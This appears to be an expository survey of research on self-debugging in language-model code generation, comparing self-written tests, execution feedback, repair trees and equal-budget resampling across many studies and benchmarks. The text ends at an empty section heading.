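In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) measured how well models debug their code using tests they wrote themselves. They used four models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Each model wrote a program and ten tests per problem, zero-shot and with greedy decoding. There were 164 problems from HumanEval+, 378 from MBPP+ and 450 from LiveCodeBench, the last set published between September 2023 and September 2024.

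For the two easier benchmarks, the researchers checked the test inputs against each function's stated requirements and the expected outputs against a reference solution. They counted a set of tests as correct only if every expected output in it was right. The percentages are for HumanEval, then MBPP:

| Model | Valid inputs | Correct outputs | Fully correct sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.6 / 94.8 | 89.8 / 85.6 | 59.1 / 58.7 |
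| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.7 / 95.8 | 89.1 / 87.4 | 56.7 / 58.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.5 / 90.8 | 84.7 / 82.1 | 49.4 / 51.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 97.2 / 94.3 | 84.8 / 77.3 | 44.5 / 44.4 |

The last column matters most for repair, because a single wrong test can send a correct program back for changes. If Qwen's mistakes on HumanEval were independent, all ten tests would be right only about 19% of the time (0.848 to the tenth power). The actual figure was 44.5%, so the mistakes were concentrated in certain problems, probably the ones the model had misunderstood, which are also where it most needs good tests.

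Larger test sets were more likely to contain a mistake. When GPT-4o wrote 20 tests per HumanEval problem instead of ten, the share of fully correct sets fell from 59% to 48%.

### Feedback from after and during execution

Chen, Tao and colleagues compared two sources of feedback. One of them, post-execution feedback, comes from the finished run. In one version, they told the model only that its program had failed. In the other, they also gave it the failed test, with the input, the expected output and either the actual output or the error message.

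In-execution feedback gives the model a test input and the values of the variables before and after each block of code, as in LDB. The model isn't told the expected output or whether the program passed, so it has to judge for itself whether the program is behaving correctly. This method uses the inputs from the model's own tests, which were nearly always valid, and discards the expected outputs, which were unreliable.

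These are the percentages of problems solved after one repair round:

| Model and benchmark | First program | Verdict only | Failed test | Variable values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | 87.8 | 87.2 | 84.1 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4o, MBPP+ | 76.5 | 76.7 | 76.2 | 77.8 |
| GPT-4o, LiveCodeBench | 46.0 | 49.3 | 46.4 | 47.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, HumanEval+ | 89.0 | 88.4 | 81.1 | 89.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, MBPP+ | 77.0 | 77.8 | 72.8 | 77.2 |
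| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, LiveCodeBench | 55.8 | 55.3 | 54.4 | 57.1 |
| Llama 3 70B, HumanEval+ | 73.8 | 65.2 | 66.5 | 70.1 |
| Llama 3 70B, MBPP+ | 71.2 | 68.3 | 64.8 | 69.6 |
| Llama 3 70B, LiveCodeBench | 30.2 | 27.8 | 25.3 | 31.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, HumanEval+ | 81.7 | 78.0 | 76.2 | 82.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, MBPP+ | 70.6 | 69.8 | 68.0 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, LiveCodeBench | 35.8 | 34.2 | 32.4 | 36.2 |

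Showing the model its failed test lowered the score in 11 of the 12 cases, usually by more than giving it only the verdict did. The same kind of message helps when the tests are correct. In an earlier version of the study, Chen, Tao and colleagues gave the models the benchmarks' own tests, and after two rounds Claude's score rose from 89.0% to 94.5% on HumanEval+ and Qwen's from 81.7% to 84.1%.

A wrong test can lead a model to break a correct program, as one of GPT-4o's failures shows. The task was to return the largest index at which a number is smaller than the one before it. GPT-4o's program correctly returned 4 for [5,4,3,2,1], but its own test expected 1. Although the prompt allowed it to return the program unchanged if there was no bug, GPT-4o rewrote the function to return the first such index, which contradicted the task description. When given only the variable values for the same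 input, it went through them block by block and kept the correct program.

Qwen, the 7-billion-parameter model, followed the general pattern. After two rounds on all 992 problems, it solved 33 fewer than at the start if it saw its failed tests, 12 fewer if it saw only the verdict, and nine more if it saw the variable values. This last kind, in-execution feedback, was clearly the safest of the three, but nine problems is a small gain. It may have been safer partly because a model that sees no report of a failure has less reason to change a working program. In-execution feedback also lowered some scores for other models. Llama dropped 3.7 points on HumanEval+ in the first round and recovered them in the second, while Claude gained slightly in the first round but finished the second below its starting scores on HumanEval+ and MBPP+.

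### Why easy problems suffered most

When given only the verdict, GPT-4o improved on LiveCodeBench almost entirely through medium-difficulty problems, where its score rose from 33.1% to 41.1%. The other models lost points overall, mostly on easy problems.

This is because a checker's false alarms lower accuracy more when more programs are correct to begin with, as in the net-change formula for self-critique. The table shows what share of the programs that failed the model's own tests were actually correct, calculated from the study's counts. It also shows how accuracy changed after one round in which the model received only the verdict.

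| Model | Easy: failures that were correct | Easy: change in points | Medium: failures that were correct | Medium: change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87% | +0.6 | 30% | +8.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89% | −3.2 | 44% | +1.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 69% | −6.3 | 10% | −1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 71% | −5.0 | 22% | +0.6 |

On easy problems, most of the programs sent back for repair were already correct. On medium problems, most were wrong, so the verdict "your program is wrong" was usually true even if the test behind it was not. This also explains why giving the model only the verdict tended to do less harm than showing it the full test. The verdict can happen to be true when the test is wrong, but a wrong expected output leads the model towards an incorrect program.

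Even a correct verdict helps only if the model can use it to fix its code. Llama's verdicts on medium problems were right nine times out of ten, yet its score fell. GPT-4o's verdicts on the hard problems were right even more often, but its score after one round stayed at 6.0%.

The models usually didn't break correct programs that failed their faulty tests. About 58% of Claude's programs for easy LiveCodeBench problems were correct but failed the tests it had written, yet its accuracy on those problems fell by only three points.

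### Reflexion and false positives

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) was early in bringing self-written tests into the repair loop. In its programming version, which mainly used GPT-4, the model reasons through the task and writes tests. The system discards any that aren't valid code and keeps up to six. If the program fails, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong, which goes into the prompt for the next attempt. The loop stops when the program passes.

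Reflexion raised GPT-4's score on HumanEval from 80.1% to 91.0% but lowered it on MBPP from 80.1% to 77.1%. Shinn and colleagues attribute the difference to false positives, which are wrong programs that pass the model's own tests. Of the programs that passed these tests, only 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval, compared with 16.3% on MBPP, where Reflexion therefore often stopped too early. Failing the tests was also a less reliable sign of an error on MBPP, where 59% of the programs that failed were correct, compared with 40% on HumanEval.

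Chen, Tao and colleagues found a similar gap for GPT-4o, with about 4% of the programs that passed its own tests being wrong on HumanEval and 12% on MBPP. Shinn and colleagues consider false negatives the lesser problem, because the model can recognise a bad test and keep its program. Models often do this, but not often enough to prevent losses on easy problems.

The 91% may also be too high. According to Chen, Tao and colleagues, Reflexion used the hidden tests to decide whether a program needed repair, so bad tests would not have led it to change correct programs.

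An experiment on 50 hard HumanEval problems, translated into Rust, measured the effects of tests and reflections separately. GPT-4 solved 60% at the first attempt and 68% with both tests and reflections. It stayed at 60% with tests alone and fell to 52% with reflections alone, because it had no test results to show when to stop and kept editing programs that already worked. The gain and the drop were each only four problems. A weaker model, StarChat-beta, scored 26% on HumanEval with or without Reflexion.

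Newer models haven't removed the difficulty, as the near-chance verdicts of the agents in Cuadron and Gupta's study show.

### Agreement between many programs and many tests

If a single test is unreliable, a system can look for agreement among many. In *CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a model writes 100 programs for a problem and, separately, up to 500 tests. CodeT runs every program on every test and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests. Each group's score is the number of programs in it multiplied by the number of tests they pass. CodeT then returns a program from the highest-scoring group, without trying to repair it.

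Suppose a model writes ten programs and ten tests for `second_largest`. Six of the tests use lists in which the largest value appears once, three handle a repeated largest value correctly, and one wrongly expects 5 for [5,5,3]. Two of the programs crash. Five remove duplicates and pass nine tests, for a score of 5 × 9 = 45. The other three leave the duplicates in and pass seven, for a score of 3 × 7 = 21, so the correct group scores more than twice as high despite the wrong test.

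CodeT assumes that wrong programs go wrong in different ways, but they can also share a misreading of the problem. One HumanEval problem asks for the sum of the "first index value, last index value" of a list, meaning those two numbers. Four of the model's programs added up the whole list and passed 138 tests, for a score of 4 × 138 = 552. Three correct programs passed 158 tests but scored 3 × 158 = 474. With one of the models, the samples for 53 of the 164 HumanEval problems included a correct program, but CodeT didn't rank one first. Chen, Zhang and colleagues attribute about 80% of these cases to the model's misunderstanding of the problem.

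With the strongest Codex model of the time, CodeT raised accuracy on HumanEval from 47.0% to 65.8% and on MBPP from 58.1% to 67.7%. On competition problems from CodeContests, accuracy rose only from 0.7% to 2.1%. CodeT also raised the MBPP accuracy of InCoder, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, from 21.3% to 34.4% using InCoder's own tests and to 50.3% using tests from the Codex model. InCoder was evidently writing many correct programs that couldn't be identified with its own tests.

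For each problem, CodeT needs 200 samples from the model, half of them for tests, and up to 50,000 program runs. Ten tests give about half of the benefit, reaching 56.5% on HumanEval. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) used CodeT as a baseline, found that writing the tests was the main source of extra computation, and cut the limit to 100 tests per problem on LiveCodeBench.

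### Repairing programs and tests together

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoSPlay*, use agreement to repair the tests as well as the programs. Their system keeps 16 of each:

1. The model sketches several ways to solve the problem and lists how each could fail. Half of the test inputs target these failures, and the other half are ordinary valid inputs.
2. The model predicts the output for each input four times. The system keeps a test only if at least three predictions agree.
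3. In each of up to five rounds, the system replaces programs that fail every test. It also rewrites the test with the fewest passes above zero, in case the test and those few programs share a mistake.
4. The model repairs the programs that fail the most widely passed test, leaving aside any that every program passes. The system then replaces tests that all or none of the programs pass, since these can't separate good programs from bad.
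5. The system returns the program that passes the most tests. It breaks ties by running the tied programs on new inputs and choosing from the largest group with matching outputs.

Passing more tests is a sign of a better program only if enough of the tests are right. Hu and colleagues work out the minimum for a simple case in which correct programs pass all the correct tests and none of the wrong ones:

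Share of tests that are correct > b / (1 − a + b)

Here *a* is the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and *b* is the chance that it passes a wrong test. If *a* is 0.4 and wrong programs rarely pass wrong tests, say *b* = 0.05, then at least 8% of the tests must be correct for correct programs to pass more tests than wrong ones. If programs and tests often share the same mistake, so that *b* = 0.3, the minimum rises to 33%.

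Hu and colleagues tested CoSPlay on 1,345 problems from four benchmarks, including LiveCodeBench and CodeContests. Before CoSPlay, 14.6% of the tests written by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were correct, and the model solved 22.1% of the problems when it used those tests to choose the best of 16 programs. CoSPlay raised the share of correct tests to 78.3% and the share of solved problems to 33.2%. The share of correct programs rose less, from 19.0% to 23.3%, so most of the gain came from choosing better among the programs.

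It is an expensive method. On samples of 200 problems, the same model gave these results:

| Method | Tokens per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 628 | 22.7% |
| Best of 16 programs, using 16 tests | 24,478 | 26.5% |
| Best of 256 programs, using 256 tests | 745,386 | 22.5% |
| SFS, an earlier search method with six tests | 17,502 | 31.0% |
| CoSPlay without repeated predictions or test updates | 90,291 | 32.5% |
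| CoSPlay without repeated predictions | 243,800 | 34.2% |
| CoSPlay | 682,293 | 37.2% |

The full CoSPlay system makes 776 calls to the model and uses over a thousand times as many tokens as a single attempt. SFS achieves more than half of the improvement with about 3% of CoSPlay's compute. Adding more unreliable tests is a waste, since the program selected as the best of 256 was no better than a single attempt.

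CoSPlay helps most on problems that are moderately hard for the model. With CoSPlay, Absolute-Zero-7B's score on problems from the competition site Codeforces fell from 11.3% to 10.0%, probably because its programs and tests were too poor to help correct each other. DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger model, rose from 39.3% to 50.0% on Codeforces but fell from 77.3% to 76.0% on the easier problems in LiveBench.

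## Repair compared with fresh attempts at equal cost

A higher score after repair doesn't show that the feedback helped, because a model that samples its programs can succeed on a second try without any feedback. The fair comparison is with blind resampling, in which the model gets the original task again without seeing the failed program. Both methods should have the same budget, measured in programs, tokens or model calls.

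### Two worked examples

Suppose that a model solves a certain problem 40% of the time and can repair a failed program 30% of the time. One attempt followed by one repair succeeds with probability

0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58

Two independent attempts succeed with probability

1 − 0.6² = 0.64

A study that reported only the first calculation would show an 18-point gain from repair, but a second fresh attempt would gain 24 points. On this problem, repair is better than a fresh attempt only if it succeeds more than 40% of the time.

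Applying that threshold to a whole benchmark with an average success rate of 40% would be a mistake. Suppose the benchmark has 100 problems, and the model solves half of them 80% of the time and the other half never. First attempts solve 40 problems and leave 60 failures, 10 on the easier problems and 50 on the problems it never solves. A second fresh attempt solves 8 of those 60, or 13%. Repair that fixes only 20% of the failures would solve 12.

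| Problems solved out of 100 | Every problem at 0.4 | Half at 0.8, half at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 40 | 40 |
| Two fresh attempts | 64 | 48 |
| Ten fresh attempts | 99 | 50 |
| One attempt, then repair that fixes 20% of failures | 52 | 52 |
| One attempt, then repair that fixes 30% of failures | 58 | 58 |

In general, a fresh attempt rescues this share of the failures:

average success rate − variance of the success rates / (1 − average success rate)

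In the mixed benchmark the variance is 0.16, which gives 0.4 − 0.16/0.6, or about 0.13. Resampling helps less when the problems differ more in difficulty. Pass@k accounts for this because researchers calculate it for each problem before averaging.

Only 10 of the easier problems are left in the mixed benchmark, so at least two of the 12 repairs must be on problems that fresh attempts would never solve. Repair can solve such problems when the failed program and its test results contain information that the model didn't get from the task description.

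### The repair tree

Olausson and colleagues compared repair with resampling for Code Llama 13B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They used HumanEval and 300 APPS tasks, of which 60 were introductory, 180 were at interview level and 60 at competition level. They arranged each model's output as a repair tree, with the task at the root. The model first writes n_p programs. For each one that fails, it writes n_fr responses, each with an explanation of the failure and a repaired program. The full tree contains this many programs:

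n_p + n_p·n_fr

The researchers compared repair with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k fresh programs passes the tests, setting k to the total number of programs in the repair run. Ten first drafts with one repair each make 20 programs, so they compared that run with pass@20. Two drafts with ten repairs each make 22 programs, so the comparison was with pass@22.

For GPT-4 on APPS, ten drafts with one repair each had a pass rate 1.05 times the baseline of fresh attempts alone. Two drafts with ten repairs each reached only 0.97 times the baseline. For GPT-4 and the other models, more first drafts helped, but more repairs per draft were rarely worth the extra compute. Olausson and colleagues suggest that a larger set of drafts is more likely to include one that is nearly right.

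Even with the best trees, repair raised pass rates only a little, by at most 8% for GPT-4 on APPS, and by at most 10% for Code Llama and 3% for GPT-3.5 on HumanEval. These gains are relative, so an 8% gain on a pass rate of 50% gives 54%. With small budgets, repair often did no better than resampling, and sometimes did worse. GPT-3.5 gained much more on competition problems, up to 34%, but probably from a low starting point, since only 1.5% of its repairs there succeeded.

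The researchers found it hard to predict when repair would outperform fresh attempts. GPT-4's repairs succeeded 28.8% of the time on introductory problems and 8.6% on competition problems, but fresh attempts also succeed less often on harder problems. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 benefited more from repair as the problems got harder, while Code Llama benefited less.

Olausson and colleagues generated one large tree per task, starting from 50 drafts, and sampled 1,000 smaller trees from it for each setting, because generating thousands of separate trees would have taken too much compute. The smaller trees share many programs, which could distort the estimates. To limit this, the researchers kept them much smaller than the large tree.

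### Feedback from stronger models and from people

A repair can fail because the model misdiagnosed the bug or because it couldn't carry out the fix. Olausson and colleagues separated these causes by having a stronger model explain the bugs while a weaker model wrote all the programs. The table shows the share of repairs that passed all the tests.

| Benchmark and programmer | Own explanations | GPT-3.5's explanations | GPT-4's explanations |
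|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Code Llama | 9.1% | 20.1% | 39.3% |
| APPS, Code Llama | 1.1% | 2.2% | – |
| APPS, GPT-3.5 | 4.7% | – | 11.5% |

In each of these pairings, repair with the stronger model's explanations beat both resampling and ordinary self-repair at every budget, so diagnosis was evidently a large part of the difficulty. However, the budget counts only programs and leaves out the cost of the explanations. The experiment also doesn't compare paying GPT-4 to explain a bug with paying it to write the program.

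The researchers then tested whether people could explain GPT-4's mistakes better than GPT-4 could. They chose 20 APPS tasks, 14 of them introductory, and took two failed GPT-4 programs for each. The 16 participants were 15 graduate students and a professional machine learning engineer. Each spent about an hour explaining what was wrong with five programs from different tasks, and two people explained each program. GPT-4 then wrote 25 repairs from each human explanation and 25 from each of two explanations of its own.

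| Difficulty | Repairs that passed with GPT-4's explanations | With human explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.6% | 62.2% |
| Interview | 19.3% | 45.7% |
| Competition | 3.7% | 14.7% |
| All | 33.3% | 52.6% |

The researchers judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations to be obviously inaccurate, compared with 7 of the 80 human ones. One task asked for the candidate with the most votes, but GPT-4's code required more than half of the votes. Its explanation recommended accepting exactly half, even though a candidate can have the most votes with less than that. Only two of the human explanations contained code, so the participants weren't just supplying the answer. Some of them also said when they were unsure, which GPT-4 never did.

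The participants saw the error message and both of GPT-4's explanations before writing their own, so the human figures are for people working with GPT-4's suggestions. The result depends mainly on the 40 programs rather than the 4,000 repairs, because for most explanations either nearly all of the 25 repairs passed or nearly none did. The researchers didn't record how long each explanation took to write, so nobody can compare human feedback with fresh attempts at equal cost.

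### Limiting the number of submissions

Olausson and colleagues let the repair loop see all the grading tests. With hidden tests, a system has to choose which programs to submit, and it may choose badly. Zheng, Decugis and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?*, used a score that includes this choice. Their score, pass n@k, is the probability of solving a problem when a system generates *k* programs and submits at most *n* of them, chosen by their results on the public tests.

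Suppose that a model has written *N* fresh programs for a problem, that *F* of them pass the public tests and that *c* of those are fully correct. Then

pass n@k = 1 − Σ [C(F, i) · C(N−F, k−i) / C(N, k)] × [C(F−c, m) / C(F, m)]

The sum runs over *i*, the number of the *k* programs that pass the public tests, and *m* is the smaller of *i* and *n*. The first bracket is the probability that exactly *i* programs pass these tests, and the second is the probability that every submitted program is wrong.

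For example, suppose four of ten programs pass the public tests, and two of those four are correct. A system draws two programs and submits one that passes. In 15 of the 45 possible draws, neither program passes. In the other 30, the submitted program is correct half the time, so pass 1@2 is 15/45, or 33%. Pass@2 is 38%, because it counts a problem as solved if either program is correct.

For repair, *k* counts every program in a conversation, including the abandoned ones. Counting this way can reverse a result. Zheng and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B competition problems from CodeContests and varied the maximum number of turns. The first turn produces a program, and each later turn is a repair. Pass@10 kept rising as they allowed more turns, but each conversation counted as one sample, however long it was. With a limit of 100 programs and ten submissions, conversations of at most three turns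 worked best.

The researchers therefore set the limit at three turns for their other experiments. They also tried reasoning prompts, which ask the model to think about the problem before coding, for instance by explaining the example inputs and outputs or describing helper functions. In one version, the model receives such a prompt only after its first program has failed. These are the pass 1@3 scores on CodeContests, in percent:

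| Method | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh programs | 27.6 | 27.3 | 32.9 |
| Fresh programs, reasoning prompts | 29.0 | 28.9 | 31.8 |
| Repair | 23.1 | 29.5 | 35.4 |
| Repair, reasoning prompts | 31.5 | 31.5 | 40.1 |

GPT-4o did worse with plain repair than with three fresh programs, but did better than with fresh programs when repair was combined with reasoning prompts. Part of that improvement comes from the prompts, since they also helped GPT-4o's fresh attempts. When both methods used reasoning prompts, repair beat fresh attempts by 2.5 points for GPT-4o, 2.6 for Llama 70B and 8.3 for Llama 405B.

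These margins may be somewhat biased toward repair, because the researchers used a temperature of 0.2, at which three fresh programs tend to resemble one another. At a temperature of 1.0, Llama 70B scored 24.1% for both fresh programs and repair without reasoning prompts. With reasoning prompts, it scored 26.4% for fresh programs and 27.7% for repair.

### Detailed feedback and similar programs

Zheng and colleagues also measured how much a program changes from one turn to the next. They gave the variables standard names so that renaming wouldn't count as a change, then compared the text of consecutive programs. The model received one of four kinds of feedback: a verdict alone, the failed tests, both the failed and the passed tests, or the variable values that LDB records. More detailed feedback made consecutive programs more alike.

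A detailed account of how the program ran keeps the model's attention on the existing code. This helps if the program has a small bug, but it is a hindrance if the whole approach is wrong and the model needs to abandon it. For `second_largest`, the variable values lead the model directly to the missing `set`. For a program that runs out of time because it tries every combination of inputs, the values only record the steps of an algorithm that can't work.

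The effect on the final scores was small, as these results for Llama 3.1 70B show:

| Feedback | Pass 1@3 | Pass 100@300 |
|---|---|---|
| None (fresh programs) | 27.3% | 53.5% |
| Bare verdict | 28.8% | 55.9% |
| Failed tests | 29.5% | 56.2% |
| Failed and passed tests | 29.5% | 55.0% |
| Variable values | 26.5% | 54.8% |

Variable values did worst of the four, but by at most three points. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a model usually fails on competition problems because it doesn't understand how to solve them. More information about the bug then makes little difference.

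### Choosing between repair and a fresh start

A fixed number of drafts and repairs suits some problems better than others. *Code Repair with LLMs gives an Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduced REx, which decides before each model call whether to start again or repair an existing program, and which program to repair.

REx treats this as a bandit problem, the statistical problem of choosing among slot machines with unknown odds. Each failed program is one machine. An empty program is another, and "repairing" it means writing a new program from scratch. For each failed program, REx describes the chance that the next repair will succeed by a probability distribution:

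Beta(1 + w·h, 1 + w·(1 − h) + N)

Here *h* is the share of tests that the program passes, *N* is the number of repairs of it that have already failed, and *w* sets how much weight the test results get. The mean of the distribution is (1 + w·h) / (2 + w + N). For a fresh start, which has no test results, the mean is 1 / (2 + N), where *N* is the number of fresh programs that have failed. With *w* set to 10, the means look like this:

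| Option | Failed tries so far | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Repair a program that passes 80% of tests | 0 | 75% |
| Repair the same program | 10 | 41% |
| Repair a program that passes 50% of tests | 0 | 50% |
| Repair a program that passes no tests | 0 | 8% |
| Start again | 5 | 14% |

These numbers are far too high as forecasts, but REx uses them only to compare the options. It favors the program that passes 80% of the tests until several repairs of it have failed, and then it favors the one that passes 50%. It favors starting again over repairing a program that passes no tests. To avoid committing too early, REx uses Thompson sampling: it draws a random number from each option's distribution and picks the option with the largest number, so every option keeps some chance of selection.

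The researchers tested REx with GPT-4 and other models on APPS, on visual puzzles, and on a software verification task in which the model finds conditions that hold throughout a loop. They compared it with simpler repair strategies, such as always repairing the program that passes the most tests. REx typically cut the number of model calls by a factor of 1.5 to 5. On APPS, it needed about half as many calls for competition problems but no fewer for introductory ones. It solved only modestly more APPS problems than the alternatives when each used the full budget of 300 calls.

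REx uses only pass rates and counts, so it can't distinguish a program with one small bug from a hopeless one that passes the same tests. *Make Every Expansion Count* (Sharony, Greenberg and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with CodeTriage. The repair model first describes three possible edits to each failed program. A separate model with 0.6 billion parameters, trained for this task, reads the test output, the diagnosis and each description, and predicts how many repair steps it would take to reach a working program. CodeTriage then tries the most promising edit across all the programs so far.

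On problems that Qwen3-Coder-30B could repair within four steps, CodeTriage needed 11.5 revisions on average to find a fix. Choosing edits at random took 16.5, and AB-MCTS, the best earlier method by this measure, took 14.6. The advantage was smaller with eleven other repair models that CodeTriage hadn't seen in training, where it solved 84.8% of the problems within 16 revisions and REx solved 83.8%. All of these searches started from a faulty program and never wrote a new one from scratch, so the results don't show whether starting again would have been better.

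### Improving the instruction instead of the program

A repair loop normally revises its latest program, so each mistake carries over into the next round. Tanaka and Sato (2026), in *Understanding Scattered Forest Search*, tested an alternative called Iterative Refinement of Repair Instructions, or IRRI. The first version of the paper called it IRTD. It works as follows:

1. The model writes several first drafts, which stay fixed from then on.
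2. For one draft, it writes instructions for a repair.
3. It applies an instruction to the draft and runs the result on tests it wrote itself.
4. If the result fails, the model notes what it has learned about the instruction.
5. It uses the accumulated notes to write better instructions, and applies them to the original drafts.

If the first repair of `second_largest` followed the instruction "sort in descending order" and failed, the next repair would again start from `sorted(xs)[-2]`, with a note that the sort order wasn't the problem.

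The idea came from an analysis of Scattered Forest Search (SFS), the search method that solved 31.0% of the problems in the comparison with CoSPlay. SFS can repair its own repairs to any depth. Tanaka and Sato ran it with GPT-4o-mini, five first drafts and up to 11 revisions, and recorded where the first correct program appeared.

| Benchmark | Solved with one program | Solved with up to 16 | First success was a draft | First success was a repaired draft | First success came later |
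|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 88.1% | 95.0% | 93.4% | 6.6% | 0% |
| MBPP | 77.6% | 86.7% | 91.6% | 7.3% | 1.2% |
| APPS | 25.0% | 39.5% | 75.3% | 24.7% | 0% |
| CodeContests | 7.9% | 18.8% | 58.1% | 41.9% | 0% |

The last three columns divide up the solved problems. On APPS, the first draft solved 25.0% of all the problems, the other four drafts added about 5 points, and single repairs added about 10. The search tried repairing a repair on only 31% of the APPS problems, and this never produced the first correct program.

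IRRI keeps the steps that produced these successes and drops the rest. With 16 programs for each method, it did about as well as SFS on HumanEval, MBPP and APPS and used slightly fewer tokens. On APPS with GPT-4o-mini, it averaged 52,900 tokens per problem, compared with 56,348 for SFS.

Tanaka and Sato also give a theoretical reason for starting with several drafts. If each draft has at least a probability *q* of being one instruction away from a correct program, the chance that at least one of *N* drafts is that close is at least 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*. With *q* = 0.3, this lower bound is 30% for one draft and 83% for five. The calculation assumes the drafts are independent, which is optimistic because drafts from the same model often reflect the same misunderstanding.

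### Equal-budget results from 2026

Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, tested resampling on problems where repair had already failed. They ran four Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters through a loop of one program and up to five repairs. They kept the problems on which the final program still ran but gave a wrong answer. Each model then tried these problems again in two ways, with six programs in either case:

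- It wrote six fresh programs.
- It wrote one new program and up to five repairs, this time with the recorded variable values as comments in the code. For `second_largest`, the line `ordered = sorted(xs)` would end with the comment `[3, 5, 5]`.

| Benchmark | Failed problems, all models | Solved by fresh programs | Solved by repair, values from one test | Solved by repair, values from all failed tests |
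|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 1,014 | 22.4% | 29.5% | 25.8% |
| HumanEval | 40 | 50.0% | 52.5% | 45.0% |
| LiveCodeBench | 449 | 6.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |

The paper's abstract gives 26.7% instead of 29.5% for repair on BigCodeBench, but both figures are higher than the 22.4% for fresh programs. The difference on HumanEval amounts to a single problem, and the lead for fresh programs on LiveCodeBench isn't statistically significant.

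The fresh programs solved more than a fifth of the BigCodeBench problems on which the original loop had used up all its repairs, so the loop had evidently used many of those repairs on unlucky first programs. Better feedback still beat resampling on this benchmark, by a margin that grew with model size, from 3 points for the 7-billion-parameter model to 11 points for the 72-billion one. Fresh attempts helped larger models less, probably because the problems a strong model still fails are ones it can't solve by trying again, like the impossible half in the worked example.

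Repair has an advantage on BigCodeBench partly because all the tests there are visible. The repair prompt includes expected outputs from the tests that grade the program, while a fresh attempt gets only the task description. LiveCodeBench has hidden tests, and when a program fails one, the model sees only a message saying so. Hidden tests don't fully explain the result there, because even on the public tests, recorded values raised the pass rate only from 27.8% to 28.5%. Adnan and Kuhn suggest that a trace helps with a slip in the code but not with a wrong algorithm, and they recommend resampling for such problems.

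*How Many Tries Does It Take?* compares up to four repairs of a first program with five fresh programs on HumanEval. The models include two from 2025, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3 32B.

| Model | Repair | Fresh programs | Tokens, repair | Tokens, fresh programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% | 112,000 | 231,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% | 155,000 | 255,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% | 102,000 | 223,000 |

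Repair matched or beat resampling with about half the tokens, but the token comparison is unfair to resampling. The repair loop stopped as soon as a program passed, while the total for fresh programs appears to cover all five samples for every problem. Qwen3 solved 144 of the 164 problems at the first attempt, so most of its fresh samples were for problems it had already solved. Its repair loop generated only 225 programs in total. At the average length of its fresh samples, 225 programs would have taken about 61,000 tokens, fewer than repair used. The two methods also used different temperatures, 0 for repair and 0.8 for fresh programs.

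An 8-billion-parameter model in the same experiment did better with fresh programs than with repair. Verma found no advantage for repair in models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

These comparisons don't include the strongest current models. The closest evidence is from GPT-5.5, which solved a net 15 more LiveCodeBench problems after reviewing its own programs, but there was no comparison with fresh attempts. GPT-5.5 had failed 33 problems before the review, so a second fresh attempt would match that gain if it solved 15 of them (45%) and a reliable method then picked the right program from each pair.

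### Counting programs or tokens

Counting programs understates the compute that repair uses, because a repair usually includes an explanation and needs a longer prompt. Suppose that a model writes a fresh program in 200 tokens and a repair in 400, half of them explanation. One repair then uses as many tokens as two fresh programs, so an attempt followed by a repair should be compared with three fresh attempts. In the first worked example, three fresh attempts reach 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, compared with 58% for repair. In the mixed benchmark, they reach only 49.6%, so repair that fixes 20% of failures still does better, at 52%. The extra attempts add little there because most of them go to impossible problems.

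Olausson and colleagues repeated their experiments using pass@t, which pairs the pass rate with the average number of tokens the model generates to reach it. When the model wrote all its drafts before any repairs, the results followed the same pattern as before. When it tried to repair each draft before writing the next, as a person might with a chatbot, repair looked somewhat worse, especially on problems that first attempts often solved. Pass@t doesn't count the tokens in the prompt, so it leaves out some of the computation that repair requires.

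Zheng and colleagues counted only programs, and they acknowledge that a completely fair comparison would also count tokens. Their reasoning prompts make the model write more text before each program, and this extra text is not included in the score.

The difference is much larger for reasoning models. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash's repair loop on HumanEval used 121,000 tokens, but counting the model's hidden reasoning would raise that to about 489,000. Gemini 2.5 Pro's total would rise from 162,000 to about 994,000. Two programs from such a model can take very different numbers of tokens, depending on the length of the reasoning behind each.

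A longer prompt doesn't always increase total token use. In Adnan and Kuhn's experiment, repair with values from a single test used fewer tokens than ordinary repair, perhaps because more loops ended early. The choice of measure can also change which method looks best. Among the earlier methods that Sharony and colleagues tested, AB-MCTS needed the fewest revisions, but REx used the fewest output tokens.

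Neither count includes waiting time. A system can generate 20 fresh programs at once, while a repair can't begin until the previous program has run. Resampling can therefore give the user an answer sooner, even when it uses more tokens.

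## What happens over repeated repair rounds

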